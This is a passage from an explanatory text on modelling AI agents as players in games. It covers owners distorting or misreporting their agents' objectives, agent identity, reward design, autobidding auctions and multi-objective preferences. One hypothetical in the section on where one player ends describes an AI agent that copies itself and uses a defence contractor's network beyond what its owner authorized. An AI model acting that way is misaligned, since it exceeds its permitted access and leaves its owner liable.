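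Confusing the program with its owner can lead a modeller to mispredict the effect of a tax. Suppose owner 1's agent maximises revenue, owner 2's maximises profit, and the government taxes firm 1 by 1 for every unit it makes. Agent 1's objective doesn't include costs, so the agents go on making 6 and 3 units, and owner 1's profit drops from 18 to 12. Owner 1 now has a reason to change the objective. Its best choice is an effective cost of 1.5, at which agent 1 makes 5 units, agent 2 makes 3.5, and owner 1 earns 12.5. The tax therefore reduces firm 1's output only after the owner changes the agent's objective. A modeller who treats the owner as choosing output directly would predict an immediate cut, while one who treats the agent's objective as permanent would predict no cut at all.

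An observer can just as easily misread the owner's wishes from the agent's code. Someone who found a revenue-maximising program inside firm 1 might conclude that its owner cared more about size than profit. That inference could be fair for a monopolist, which has no rival to influence. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's assumption that an agent's welfare equals its designer's is safest in such cases.

Owners choose their agents' models and tools as well as their objectives. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) describes two companies whose agents bargain over a contract. Each company picks an expensive or a cheap language model, and the second can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices. In the only equilibrium, both pick the cheap model, the second company uses the tool, and each gets 3.90. With expensive models and no tool, the first would get 3.91 and the second 4.23. The first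 company would gain only 0.01, and the payoffs come from illustrative formulas, so the example shows only that companies can end up with choices that leave both worse off. If a platform bans the tool, the companies' combined payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47, although the second company's falls slightly, to 3.85.

### Owners who mislead their own agents

Many agents learn how to play from experience, and their owners supply only a few facts, such as what a sale is worth. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) asked whether owners should supply these facts truthfully. In their model, each owner reports its payoffs to its own learning agent once. The agents then play the same game against each other many times, and each owner receives its average true payoff. The reports are the owners' moves in a game between them, which Kolumbus and Nisan call a meta-game.

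The agents minimise regret. An agent's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by playing its best single action in every round, with the others' play unchanged. Many standard learning algorithms push average regret towards zero. Honest reporting may not be best even though each agent ends up responding well to the others, because the others are also learning, and what they learn depends on how this agent plays.

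Kolumbus and Nisan's simplest example has one owner whose agent chooses Top or Bottom, while the rival's agent chooses Left or Right. The first owner's true payoffs are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 3 |
| Bottom | 2 | 4 |

Bottom is a dominant strategy. The rival does one unit better with Left against Bottom and with Right against Top. With honest reports, the agents settle on Bottom and Left, and the first owner gets 2.

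Suppose the first owner instead reports that Top and Left together are worth 5. The agents' game then has only a mixed equilibrium. Let *q* be the probability of Left. The first agent is indifferent between its actions when 5*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 2*q* + 4(1 − *q*), so *q* = 1/4, and it plays Top half the time to keep the rival agent indifferent. The first owner now averages 3 under its true payoffs instead of 2, and bigger exaggerations bring the average close to 3.5. The rival owner can then gain by misreporting as well. When both misreport, the agents play Top and Right almost all the time. The first owner gets about 3 and the rival owner about 4, which is more than either would get if both told the truth.

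This is an instance of a general theorem by Kolumbus and Nisan. Suppose one player has a dominant strategy but would get a different outcome by publicly choosing its action first and letting the other respond. That player's owner can then gain by misreporting, provided the agent accepts a wide enough range of reports. So even when an agent has a dominant strategy, its owner may still have to consider the other player when deciding what to report.

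The theory of learning agents also removes Fershtman and Judd's requirement that the rival's agent see the first agent's objective, because a learning agent adapts to the play itself. In quantity competition like that in the duopoly example, regret-minimising agents on average approach the equilibrium of the game their owners report. Each owner therefore tells its agent that a unit costs 0.6, and both earn 11.52 as before. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that honest reports are stable in these markets only if neither firm has any costs, or if at least one firm would produce nothing under honest reporting. A firm with much lower costs than its rival can sometimes understate them so far that it drives the rival out of the market, and then it does profit.

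In games like matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other to differ, an owner gains by misreporting if the other reports honestly, but if both misreport, they get the same payoffs as in honest play. So misreporting by both owners can help both, hurt both or change nothing, depending on the game.

An owner can gain by misreporting its value to its own agent even in a second-price auction, where honest bidding is a dominant strategy. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, simulated two agents that bid repeatedly for the same kind of item, one with a value of 1 and the other with a value of 0.5. The agents used multiplicative weights, an algorithm that raises the probability of bids that would have done well. The agent with the lower value soon lost every auction. Since all its bids then earned nothing, it could not learn which was best,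 and its bids stayed spread out between 0 and 0.5. The winner therefore paid about 0.27 on average, instead of the 0.5 it would have paid if the loser had bid its full value.

In a second-price auction, an owner can gain by misreporting its value to the learning agent that bids for it. If the owner's true value is 0.4 and the rival's is 0.5, an owner who reports honestly loses every auction. An owner who reports 1 wins them all, pays about 0.27, and gains about 0.13 each time. In a first-price auction, where winners pay what they bid, Kolumbus and Nisan find that honest reports are best in the long run, as long as the bidding settles into a stable pattern. Learning agents therefore reverse the usual ranking of the two auctions, in which the second-price auction is the one that rewards honesty.

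The simulation has only two bidders, and their values never change. Kolumbus and Nisan expect the seller's loss to be smaller with many advertisers whose values vary. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) shows that an auctioneer can also add some randomness to the auction, which makes honest reports to one's own agent nearly optimal again.

### The preference selection game

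In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) turn Schelling's idea into a two-stage game that they call a preference selection game. People first choose the payoff functions of their AI agents, and the agents then bargain over a surplus. An owner usually wants a delegate who is less desperate for a deal than the owner. A human delegate with exactly the right attitude is hard to find, but a designer can in principle give an AI agent almost any preferences.

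Suppose two agents have to split $100 and get nothing if they disagree. One owner gives its agent a payoff function that ranks any share below $70 as worse than no deal. If the other side knows this, its agent does best to accept $30. But if both owners do this, no split is acceptable to both agents, and they get nothing.

Hadfield and Koh warn of a "race to the bottom" of this kind, but they do not solve the game, and the outcome depends partly on what each owner knows about the other's choice. In the $100 example, an owner who learned of the other's choice in time would back down, because $30 is better than nothing. The danger is greatest when owners choose at the same moment or can't see what the other has chosen. In the duopoly, by contrast, each owner wants to distort its agent's objective even when it knows that the other has done so.

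The model also assumes that agents have the preferences their owners ask for. Hadfield and Koh doubt this for agents built by machine learning, because a designer can't be sure what such an agent is optimising.

### Where one player ends and another begins

So far each owner has had one agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical homeowner in 2030 who accepts an offer to speed up a slow internet connection. The homeowner's AI agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends cheaper agents to test nearby networks. Months later the FBI calls, because the system has been using a defence contractor's network. It isn't clear whether the original and its copies were one agent or eighteen, or whether the other models belonged to the same agent.

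Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers have to decide where one agent ends and another begins. A self-driving car may get the same software updates as every other car of its make, based partly on data from those cars, which makes treating each car as a separate agent awkward. Yet a buyer may expect the car to put its own passengers first and to keep its location private. The boundary can also differ by purpose. For example, cars could decide selfishly while sharing all their data, or altruistically while sharing very little.

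Memory matters as much as motive. Conitzer suggests that two parts of a system that share no information may count as separate agents, and so may a single part whose memory is wiped before it starts work for a new user. For a modeller this means checking two things. If the eighteen copies have the same payoff function and pool everything they know, one player is enough. If they have the same payoff function but different information, they are more like a team whose members have to guess what the others will do. If their payoff functions differ, they are separate players even when they run the same code. (How copies should reason about one another is a further problem, which comes up with deterministic agents.)

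Courts also need to draw these lines. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action of an AI to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out lasting AI units with coherent goals. Thin identity tells us who the player is in a game among owners, and thick identity does the same for a game among agents. Arbel and colleagues want both, because a penalty on the owner may not deter an agent that the owner can't fully control. They propose a new kind of company that humans own and AIs run. The AIs in charge would have reason to share control only with others that have the same goals, since they could lose the company's money and computing power if they chose badly. Companies that did so would tend to fail. If competition works as well as they expect, this would make the player's boundaries clear.

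A single AI can also advise many people who think of themselves as separate players. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) treats the advisers as the players. Each adviser tries to maximize the total payoff of its own clients, who follow its instructions and meet other advisers' clients at random.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates gives up 1 unit and gives the partner 3, whatever the partner does. A lone player counts only the loss, but an adviser with a share *p* of the population also counts the partner's gain when the partner is a client, which happens with probability *p*. The adviser therefore gains 3*p* − 1 on average from each instruction to cooperate, and does best to recommend cooperation if it advises more than a third of the population. Two advisers with half the population each would recommend cooperation,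 while four with a quarter each would recommend defection.

Being the larger adviser is a disadvantage in this game. Suppose one adviser has 90% of the population as clients and recommends cooperation, while the other has 10% and recommends defection. The larger adviser's clients average 2.7, and the smaller adviser's clients, who mostly meet cooperators, average 3.7. But Shaki and colleagues find that the larger adviser's clients do better in a game that rewards being in the majority.

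They also prove that if each adviser serves only one side, such as only buyers or only sellers, the possible outcomes of a game played once are the equilibria of the original game, because no adviser has clients on both sides of the same interaction. When the game is repeated, advisers can sustain almost any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on it, by punishing any adviser that departs from the plan. The hard part of the proof is identifying which adviser to punish, since nobody sees who advised whom.

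The model's weak point is its assumption that clients always follow the advice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a client who ignores the advice to cooperate gains 1 unit every time, though Shaki and colleagues cite experiments in which people followed AI advice against their own judgement. The model also assumes fixed client shares, but in the 90–10 example a client of the large adviser would do better by switching to the small one. Shaki and colleagues present the model as a possible future and make no claim about how today's systems behave. Online advertising already comes close, since a single bidding platform may act for several advertisers competing for the same space.

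If all the players hand their decisions to the same intermediary, the range of possible outcomes can widen further. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) allows the intermediary to choose any combination of actions that gives each player at least what it could guarantee on its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the players act separately. Each player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting, so the intermediary can choose either mutual defection or mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3.

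## Turning a stated objective into a payoff function

After choosing the players, a modeller must give each one a payoff function. A program's code often contains a candidate. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, lists counterparts of the utility function in AI systems, including the reward functions that learning agents maximise and the loss functions that image classifiers minimise. Such a function may rank outcomes correctly and still be the wrong payoff function, because game theory also uses the size of the payoffs to weigh risks.

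### What the numbers have to mean

In 1947 von Neumann and Morgenstern proved when suitable numbers exist. They considered an agent choosing among lotteries, each of which is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The agent's preferences have to meet four conditions:

1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
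3. Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is. The same holds for any other odds.

An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some function. We can build this function by assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. An outcome B in between is worth 0.7 if the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. A coin toss between B and the worst outcome is then as good as a 35% chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise. Every lottery can be reduced to some chance of the best outcome in this way, and the agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

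The theorem fixes the function except for its scale and zero point, which are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If the three outcomes get 150, 120 and 50 instead of 1, 0.7 and 0, a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst is worth 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 50 = 110, so the agent still prefers B at 120. Squaring the original numbers keeps the outcomes in the same order but changes the agent's choice. B falls from 0.7 to 0.49 while the gamble is still worth 0.6, so the agent now prefers the gamble.

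The way a program scores outcomes determines its attitude to risk, whether or not the programmer thought about it. A program that maximises expected dollars will stake $1,000 on a 20% chance of $10,000, because the gamble is worth $2,000 on average. A program that maximises the expected square root of dollars will decline, because keeping the $1,000 scores about 32 and the gamble scores only 20 on average. As Naudé explains, a linear function makes an agent risk-neutral, a concave one (in which each further dollar adds less than the last) makes it risk-averse, and a convex one makes it risk-seeking.

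In the St Petersburg paradox, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays $2ⁿ if that happens on toss *n*. Each possible length of the game adds (1/2)ⁿ × 2ⁿ = $1 to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite. Few people would pay much to play, but a program that maximises expected dollars would pay any price. If the payoff is the logarithm of the prize, the game is worth the same as $4 for certain.

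Zlotkin and Rosenschein's postmen example also depends on this choice. The postmen toss a coin to decide who travels 8 units and who travels none. For each postman, this gamble is as good as a certain trip of 4 units only because payoff is linear in distance. If a robot's battery ran out after 7 units, its owner would not value the gamble and the certain trip equally.

Some predictions depend only on how a player ranks the outcomes. Squaring every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, leaves defection dominant. A mixed equilibrium also depends on how far apart the payoffs are. Suppose player 1 can take a safe option worth 0.7, or a risky one worth 1 if player 2 plays Left and 0 if player 2 plays Right. Player 2 does best with Left against the safe option and Right against the risky one. In equilibrium, player 2 plays Left 70% of the time, which makes player 1 indifferent between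 the two options. Squaring player 1's payoffs changes that to 49%. In a mixed equilibrium, a mistake about one player's attitude to risk therefore produces a wrong prediction about the other player.

The theorem also provides no common unit for comparing players' utilities. The postmen avoid this problem by maximising the product of their gains, since multiplying one postman's gains by 10 leaves the best deal unchanged. Maximising the sum would require a shared unit, such as miles or money.

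### Functions inferred from choices and functions written in code

Economists usually have to infer people's preferences from their choices, an approach that Naudé traces to Frank Ramsey and Paul Samuelson. The theorem supports this because it requires only that the agent's choices fit the function, not that the agent calculate anything. But an inferred function covers only the kinds of choice someone has observed, and it depends on what the agent believed at the time. A person who refuses a 60% chance of a prize may dislike risk, or may think the real chance is 40%.

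A written utility function assigns numbers even to outcomes that have never occurred. But the stated objective can be a poor guide to the effective payoff function, because the program's computation or beliefs may be wrong, or its sensors may not measure what the designer intended.

### When a different reward works better

Designers usually reward a learning agent using the same objective they use to evaluate it. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tests whether this is wise when the agent has limited abilities. The designer in the paper has no rival to influence, unlike owners who misstate an agent's objective to gain a strategic advantage.

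In one example, a simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors on a three-by-three grid. There is one worm at a time, at the end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, so the obvious reward is 1 for eating and 0 for everything else. The bird learns from experience where each move leads and picks the move with the highest total reward over the next *d* steps, giving slightly less weight to later rewards. From the worst starting point, it has to look 8 steps ahead to find the worm. A bird that plans only 3 steps ahead will often find no reward on any path. All its moves then look equally good, and it wanders at random.

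Sorg and colleagues compared this reward with one of the form

β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten) + β₂ × (1 − 1/*c*),

where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last made the same move in the same situation. The second term is 0 for a move it made one step ago and close to 1 for a move it hasn't made for a long time. If β₂ is positive, the bird keeps trying what it has neglected and so searches the corridors systematically. For each planning depth, Sorg and colleagues looked for the weights that led the bird to eat the most worms.

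The best reward of this form did at least as well as the designer's own measure at every planning depth. It made no difference to a bird that didn't plan, since that bird moved at random under any reward. It also made no difference to a bird that planned 8 or more steps ahead, which already behaved perfectly. The gains were large at depths between these two. In some cases, changing the reward helped as much as letting the bird plan two steps further.

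In a second experiment the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but couldn't see a worm until it was on the same square. It also kept no record of where it had looked since its last meal. These were the results:

| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0086 |
| Given the best reward found | 74.5 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked | 115.3 |

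The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random, because it planned carefully with a model that couldn't predict where the food would be. The bird with the best reward, which gave eating a weight of 0.147 and novelty a weight of 0.989, came much closer to maximising the worms it ate than the bird rewarded only for eating. A modeller who used each bird's stated objective as its payoff function in a game would mispredict both birds.

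Other experiments gave the agent a faulty picture of its surroundings. In one, it couldn't distinguish between two squares in a dark room, so it kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, as if it might come out on the other. A penalty for visiting places where its predictions failed made it walk around the room instead. This raised its score from 13.8 worms per 1,000 steps to 89.5, close to the 90.3 of the best route that avoids the room. The same weights worked well in a different world, where a fan blew the agent away from its food.

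Sorg and colleagues built these worlds to illustrate their point, and they found the weights by simulating many agents in them, which a designer can't always do. They also used a standard task from other researchers, in which a two-jointed arm must swing its tip above a line. The usual reward is −1 for every step until it succeeds. A reward that also counted the height of the tip led to faster learning in all but the crudest version of the agent. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) later developed a method for improving the reward while the agent is running.

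One conjecture is that an agent without limits would never gain from a reward that differs from its designer's goal. If it is right, the gap between the most useful reward and the designer's goal should close as agents improve, at least when the designer can write the goal down correctly.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

A simple goal, such as eating worms, is easy to write down correctly. Most owners want many things at once, and Hadfield and Koh compare the difficulty of specifying a reward to that of writing a complete contract. An employer can't list everything an employee should do in every situation. When something unexpected comes up, the employee can fall back on custom or common sense, and a court can settle a dispute. But a program that only maximises a written reward gives no weight to anything the reward leaves out.

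Suppose an owner tells a shopping agent to pay as little as possible for a lamp. One seller offers it for $50 with delivery tomorrow, and another for $49 with delivery in a month. The agent buys the $49 lamp. The owner can add a term for delivery time, but then has to decide how many dollars to add to the price for each day of waiting, and the next purchase may go wrong because the objective leaves out the returns policy. The agent already maximises its stated objective perfectly, so a better algorithm would not help. Its stated and effective payoffs agree, but both differ from what the owner wants.

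When many people use such agents, Hadfield and Koh expect some to get goods that don't suit them, and prices may stop reflecting what people want. The price problem disappears if the market is large and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero, but it remains if many agents share a bias, for instance towards one marketplace. However, Hadfield and Koh also cite a model by Dai and Koh in which agents' distorted choices lower prices enough to leave consumers better off overall.

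Small errors in how an agent represents its owner can matter a great deal when the owner cares about many features at once. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang in which AI copies of people search an unlimited population of other copies for a good match. Each copy represents its original slightly inaccurately. When there are enough features to match on, people do better by meeting just two others in person than by relying on their copies' search.

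### Bidders that maximise value

In online advertising, the stated objective is public and differs from the one economists usually assume. According to *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026), automated bidding is now the most common way to manage ad campaigns. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The advertiser sets a goal and some limits, for example to get as many sales as possible at an average cost of no more than $20 each. A bidding agent turns these into a bid for every auction, using predictions of how likely each viewer is to click or buy.

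If *v* is the value of an ad slot and *p* is its price, a profit maximiser's payoff is the sum of *v* − *p* over the slots it wins. Many bidding agents instead maximise the sum of *v* alone, while keeping total value at least τ times total spending, where τ is the return target.

Suppose an agent must get at least 1 unit of value per unit it spends across two second-price auctions. The slots are worth 10 and 4 to it, and the highest rival bids are 2 and 9. If it bids its true values, it wins only the first slot and pays 2 for a value of 10. If it instead bids more than 9 in the second auction, it wins both slots and pays 11 for a value of 14. This still meets the target, so a value maximiser should overbid, whereas a profit maximiser should not because its profit would fall from 8 to 3. Truthful bidding is therefore not a dominant strategy for the value maximiser, even though the auction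 and the values are the same for both. If the target were 1.5, the agent could spend only 9.33 for a value of 14, so it would have to give up the second slot.

Even an advertiser who cares about profit may choose this objective. In *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) point out that firms often fix an advertising budget first and then try to get as much as possible for it. It is also hard to put a money value on a click, and easier to check afterwards whether an agent met a target than whether it maximised profit.

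In second-price auctions, an agent of this kind can bid by multiplying all its values by the same number. For a target of 1, Aggarwal and colleagues give this multiplier as 1 + 1/α, where α measures how much extra value the agent could get if the target were slightly looser. When the target doesn't bind, as in the example, α is 0 and the agent can bid as high as it likes. When α is 1, it bids twice its values, as it would if it maximised *v* − *p*/2 with no target. More generally, the agent behaves as if each dollar spent counted for α/(1 + α) of a dollar. A modeller could call that its effective payoff function, but α depends on the rivals' bids, so the function changes when the competition does, even though the stated objective stays the same.

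When an agent has a target to meet, researchers often set its payoff to minus infinity whenever it misses. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Auction Design with ROI-Constrained Bidders* for bidders that maximise profit subject to a return target. If the rule applies to each outcome separately, it violates the continuity condition, because even a one-in-a-million chance of missing the target outweighs any possible gain.

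If the target applies only on average, the agent can violate the independence condition. Suppose the target is at least 1 unit of value per unit spent, and two campaigns each cost 8. The first brings a value of 14 and the second a value of 6. The agent would rather do nothing than run the second campaign, which misses the target. Independence then requires it to prefer a coin toss between the first campaign and nothing to a coin toss between the two campaigns. But the toss between the two campaigns meets the target, with an average value of 10 at a cost of 8, while the other toss averages a value of only 7 at a cost of 4. An agent that maximises average value subject to the target therefore picks the toss between the two campaigns. No payoff function over single outcomes can represent both preferences, so the modeller has to keep the target as a separate constraint.

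### Auctions among value maximisers

When every bidder maximises value, slots can go to advertisers who value them less. Suppose the rival bids in the example come from one advertiser who values the slots at 2 and 9. The best assignment gives the first slot to the agent and the second to the rival, for a total value of 19. But if the agent bids three times its values, 30 and 12, the rival would have to pay 12 for the second slot, which is worth only 9 to it, and would miss its own target. The agent therefore keeps both slots, and the total value is 14.

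The loss can't be much bigger than this. In second-price auctions, every equilibrium among such bidders yields at least half of the best possible total value. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) proves the same bound for pages that sell several positions at once, under both of the standard payment rules. For single slots and a target of 1, the argument is short:

1. Each slot goes either to the bidder who should have it or to somebody who pays at least that bidder's bid.
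2. That bid is at least the bidder's value, since such a bidder never gains by bidding less. So the winners' total value plus their total payments is at least the best possible value.
3. The winners' payments can't exceed their total value, because they all meet their targets. Their total value is therefore at least half of the best possible.

In the example, the winner's value of 14 plus its payments of 11 comes to 25, which is more than 19.

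Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* that deciding whether a market has an equilibrium even slightly better than the one-half guarantee is NP-hard. A platform that wants to do better therefore has no efficient way to decide this in all cases unless P = NP.

The bidders may also never reach an equilibrium. In their chaos paper, Anagnostides and colleagues study agents that raise their multiplier while they are getting more value than they spend and lower it when they are spending too much. Groups of these agents can closely imitate Chua's circuit, a chaotic electronic circuit. A tiny error in measuring the starting bids then grows exponentially, so nobody can forecast the bids far ahead, even knowing every agent's objective and values. That construction needs a carefully arranged market, but when agents adjust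 in separate, large steps, two agents and two slots are enough to produce chaos.

Profit maximisers can also be difficult to model if their programs limit how they bid. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian, 2026) considers agents that maximise profit across several simultaneous first-price auctions but must use a single multiplier for all their bids. An agent that raises its multiplier to win one more item also pays more for every item it was already winning. Even with two bidders and two items, there may be no equilibrium in which each bidder settles on one multiplier. When such an equilibrium exists, it yields at least 63% of the best possible total value. These agents have the textbook objective, and the difficulty comes entirely from the restriction on their bids, so a modeller has to read the code that imposes it as well as the stated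 objective.

Some researchers redesign the auction to fit the bidders. In Zhuang and colleagues' model, a bidder that values an item at 10 and requires a return of 2 can pay at most 5. They show that if an honest auction's rules involve no randomness, they can depend on essentially nothing but these maximum payments. Sellers can then run something close to a standard revenue-maximising auction, using the maximum payments in place of the values. If no bidder requires a return above 2, this earns at least about half of what the best honest auction could. *Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers* (2026) warns that auctions designed for profit maximisers may perform badly with value maximisers, and treats the auction as a market in which buyers take prices as given.

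*Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (Caragiannis, Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) studies a system for advertisers limited only by budgets, which scales down each advertiser's bids until the advertiser can afford what it wins. The system earns at least half of the most a seller could get by charging each buyer a different price. This guarantee takes the advertisers' reports as given, but advertisers may have reason to understate them. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) gives a second-price example in which an advertiser with a budget of 20 wins more by telling its agent that it has only 10.

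### Testing a stated objective

Before using a stated objective as a payoff function in a game, a modeller can test whether the agent's behaviour matches it. Most such tests need only a simulator and a way to edit the agent's inputs.

1. Offer the agent a certain middling outcome or a gamble between the best and the worst, and vary the odds until it switches. If the code scores the three outcomes 0, 70 and 100, it should switch at 70%. If it switches at 49%, something is squaring the scores.
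2. Multiply every payoff by 10. An exact maximiser won't change its choices. An agent that follows the quantal response formula will make fewer mistakes, because the change has the same effect as multiplying λ by 10, so the modeller has to keep the original scale.
3. Find out whether the score applies to whole outcomes or to single steps. Adding a constant to every outcome is harmless, but adding 2 to each step's reward in the swinging-arm task turns −1 into +1 and gives the agent a reason never to finish.
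4. Let the agent plan further ahead, or give it better information. If its behaviour changes, its limits were shaping its choices, and the stated objective alone would not have predicted them.
5. Push the agent just past each constraint. If the rival in the second ad auction bids 13 instead of 9, both slots together cost 15 and are worth only 14, so an agent with a strict target of 1 should drop the second slot. An agent that merely pays a small penalty for missing the target may keep it. The modeller also needs to know whether the target covers a day, a month or the whole campaign.
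6. Search for outcomes that score well and show them to the owner. The lamp that arrives a month late would turn up here.
7. Fit a payoff function to some of the agent's choices and compare its predictions for the remaining choices with those of the stated objective. If the fitted function predicts better, use it to model what the agent does.

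## Deciding whether one payoff function is enough

Fitting a payoff function to an agent's choices makes sense only if some payoff function can fit them. There may be no such function if the agent has goals that don't share a scale, cares about more than outcomes, or doesn't choose by maximising.

### Goals that do not share a scale

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness condition allows indifference but not options that an agent can't compare. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes indifference, which someone might feel between an apple and a banana, from having no preference, which may happen with virtues like justice and mercy. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds $10 to the salary. Someone who can't compare the jobs may still be undecided after the bonus, even though they would rather have the first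 job with the extra $10 than without it. Assigning one number to each option can't reproduce this pattern.

Incomplete preferences can leave a game without a useful prediction. Suppose Conitzer and Oesterheld's two charitable funds each want to spend more on both the climate and their own town's streets, but have no view on how to trade one off against the other. Moving a dollar between the two always improves one and worsens the other, so neither fund ever clearly prefers to change its split, and every possible division of the money is an equilibrium.

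An agent with lexicographic preferences compares options the way a dictionary orders words. It looks at its most important goal first and uses the next goal only to break exact ties. Take a delivery robot that puts safety before any profit. To imitate it with a single number, we could score each option as

profit − *W* × (probability of an accident).

If *W* is $1 billion, the imitation will take on extra risk for $100 whenever that risk is below one in 10 million, but the real robot would refuse. Raising *W* to $1 trillion lowers the limit to one in 10 billion, but any finite *W* leaves some risks small enough for the imitation to accept. An infinite *W* doesn't work either, because options with a 1% and a 50% chance of an accident would both be worth minus infinity, and the robot prefers the first.

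A finite weight is enough to match the strict rule if unequal risks always differ by some minimum amount and profits have a ceiling. For example, if that minimum is one in a million and no more than $1,000 is ever at stake, any *W* above $1 billion produces the same choices as the strict rule. Developers use the same idea in training. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents on a score between 0 and 1 for the final answer, plus a bonus of at most 0.25 for progress in finding the right material. An answer that scores 1 therefore always beats one that scores 0, but the priority isn't strict, because an answer that scores 0.6 with the full bonus beats one that scores 0.8 with none.

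Strict priorities are awkward in practice because two options hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, so the robot would almost never consider profit. If its designer told it to ignore differences in risk smaller than one in a million, its preferences could run in a circle, which would break the transitivity condition as well. For example, three routes might have risks of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 in a million and profits of $1, $2 and $3. The robot would prefer the second route to the first and the third to the second, because it ignores both differences in risk, but it would prefer the first to the third because that difference is large enough to count. The designer could avoid this by sorting risks into fixed bands.

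A strict priority can even leave a game with no equilibrium. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that saves $1 of time, and a vandal can make the effort to block it, which causes a crash if the robot takes it. If the robot counts a crash as a loss of $10,000, there is a mixed equilibrium in which the vandal blocks the shortcut about once in 10,000 times. A robot that puts safety first avoids the shortcut if there is any chance that it is blocked. The vandal then has no reason to block it, but if the vandal never blocks it, the robot takes it, and the vandal wants to block it again. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, note more generally that a Nash equilibrium need not exist when payoffs are lists of numbers.

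Someone who drives across town to save $10 accepts a slightly higher risk of dying in exchange for money, even though people often say that safety comes first. Vamplew and colleagues argue that humans and other animals nevertheless have goals that can't be combined into one signal. For example, pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, and separate biological systems deal with each. This evidence about how bodies work doesn't rule out a single payoff function that takes current pain and hunger as inputs and describes the resulting choices. In a program, the answer may depend on whether a line of code adds up weighted scores or compares scores in order of priority.

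### What a single reward can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of all goals as maximising an expected total reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis has to exclude goals that are incomparable or have no common measure.

In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising reward is sufficient to produce intelligence and all its associated abilities. They wrote that a single number can represent weighted combinations of goals, and that methods for handling several goals solve special cases. Vamplew and colleagues replied that the single reward is the special case, since a list of rewards can have just one entry. They also objected that weighted sums miss some reasonable compromises. Suppose an agent can score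 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, or 4 for each. With weights *w* and 1 − *w*, the compromise is always worth 4, while the better of the two extremes is worth at least 5, so no weights will select the compromise.

But a payoff function doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If the payoff is the lower of the two scores, the compromise is worth 4 and each extreme is worth 0. Like a bidder's return target, this rule causes a problem only when the agent applies it to averages. A coin toss between the extremes averages 5 for both speed and comfort, so the agent prefers the toss to either of its possible outcomes. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger argument in lexicographic preferences, which they also cite.

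Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked what a designer can express with a Markov reward, which depends on the agent's current situation and action but not on its past. No such reward can express the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, where any direction will do. A smaller example shows why. A robot alternates between two rooms and presses button 1 or 2 in each, and its task is to press a different button in each room. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the total reward it gets from pressing button 1 or button 2 in the first room, and *y*₁ and *y*₂ the same for the second. The designer needs *x*₁ + *y*₂ and *x*₂ + *y*₁ both to be larger than *x*₁ + *y*₁ and *x*₂ + *y*₂. This is impossible, because the first two sums add up to the same total as the last two.

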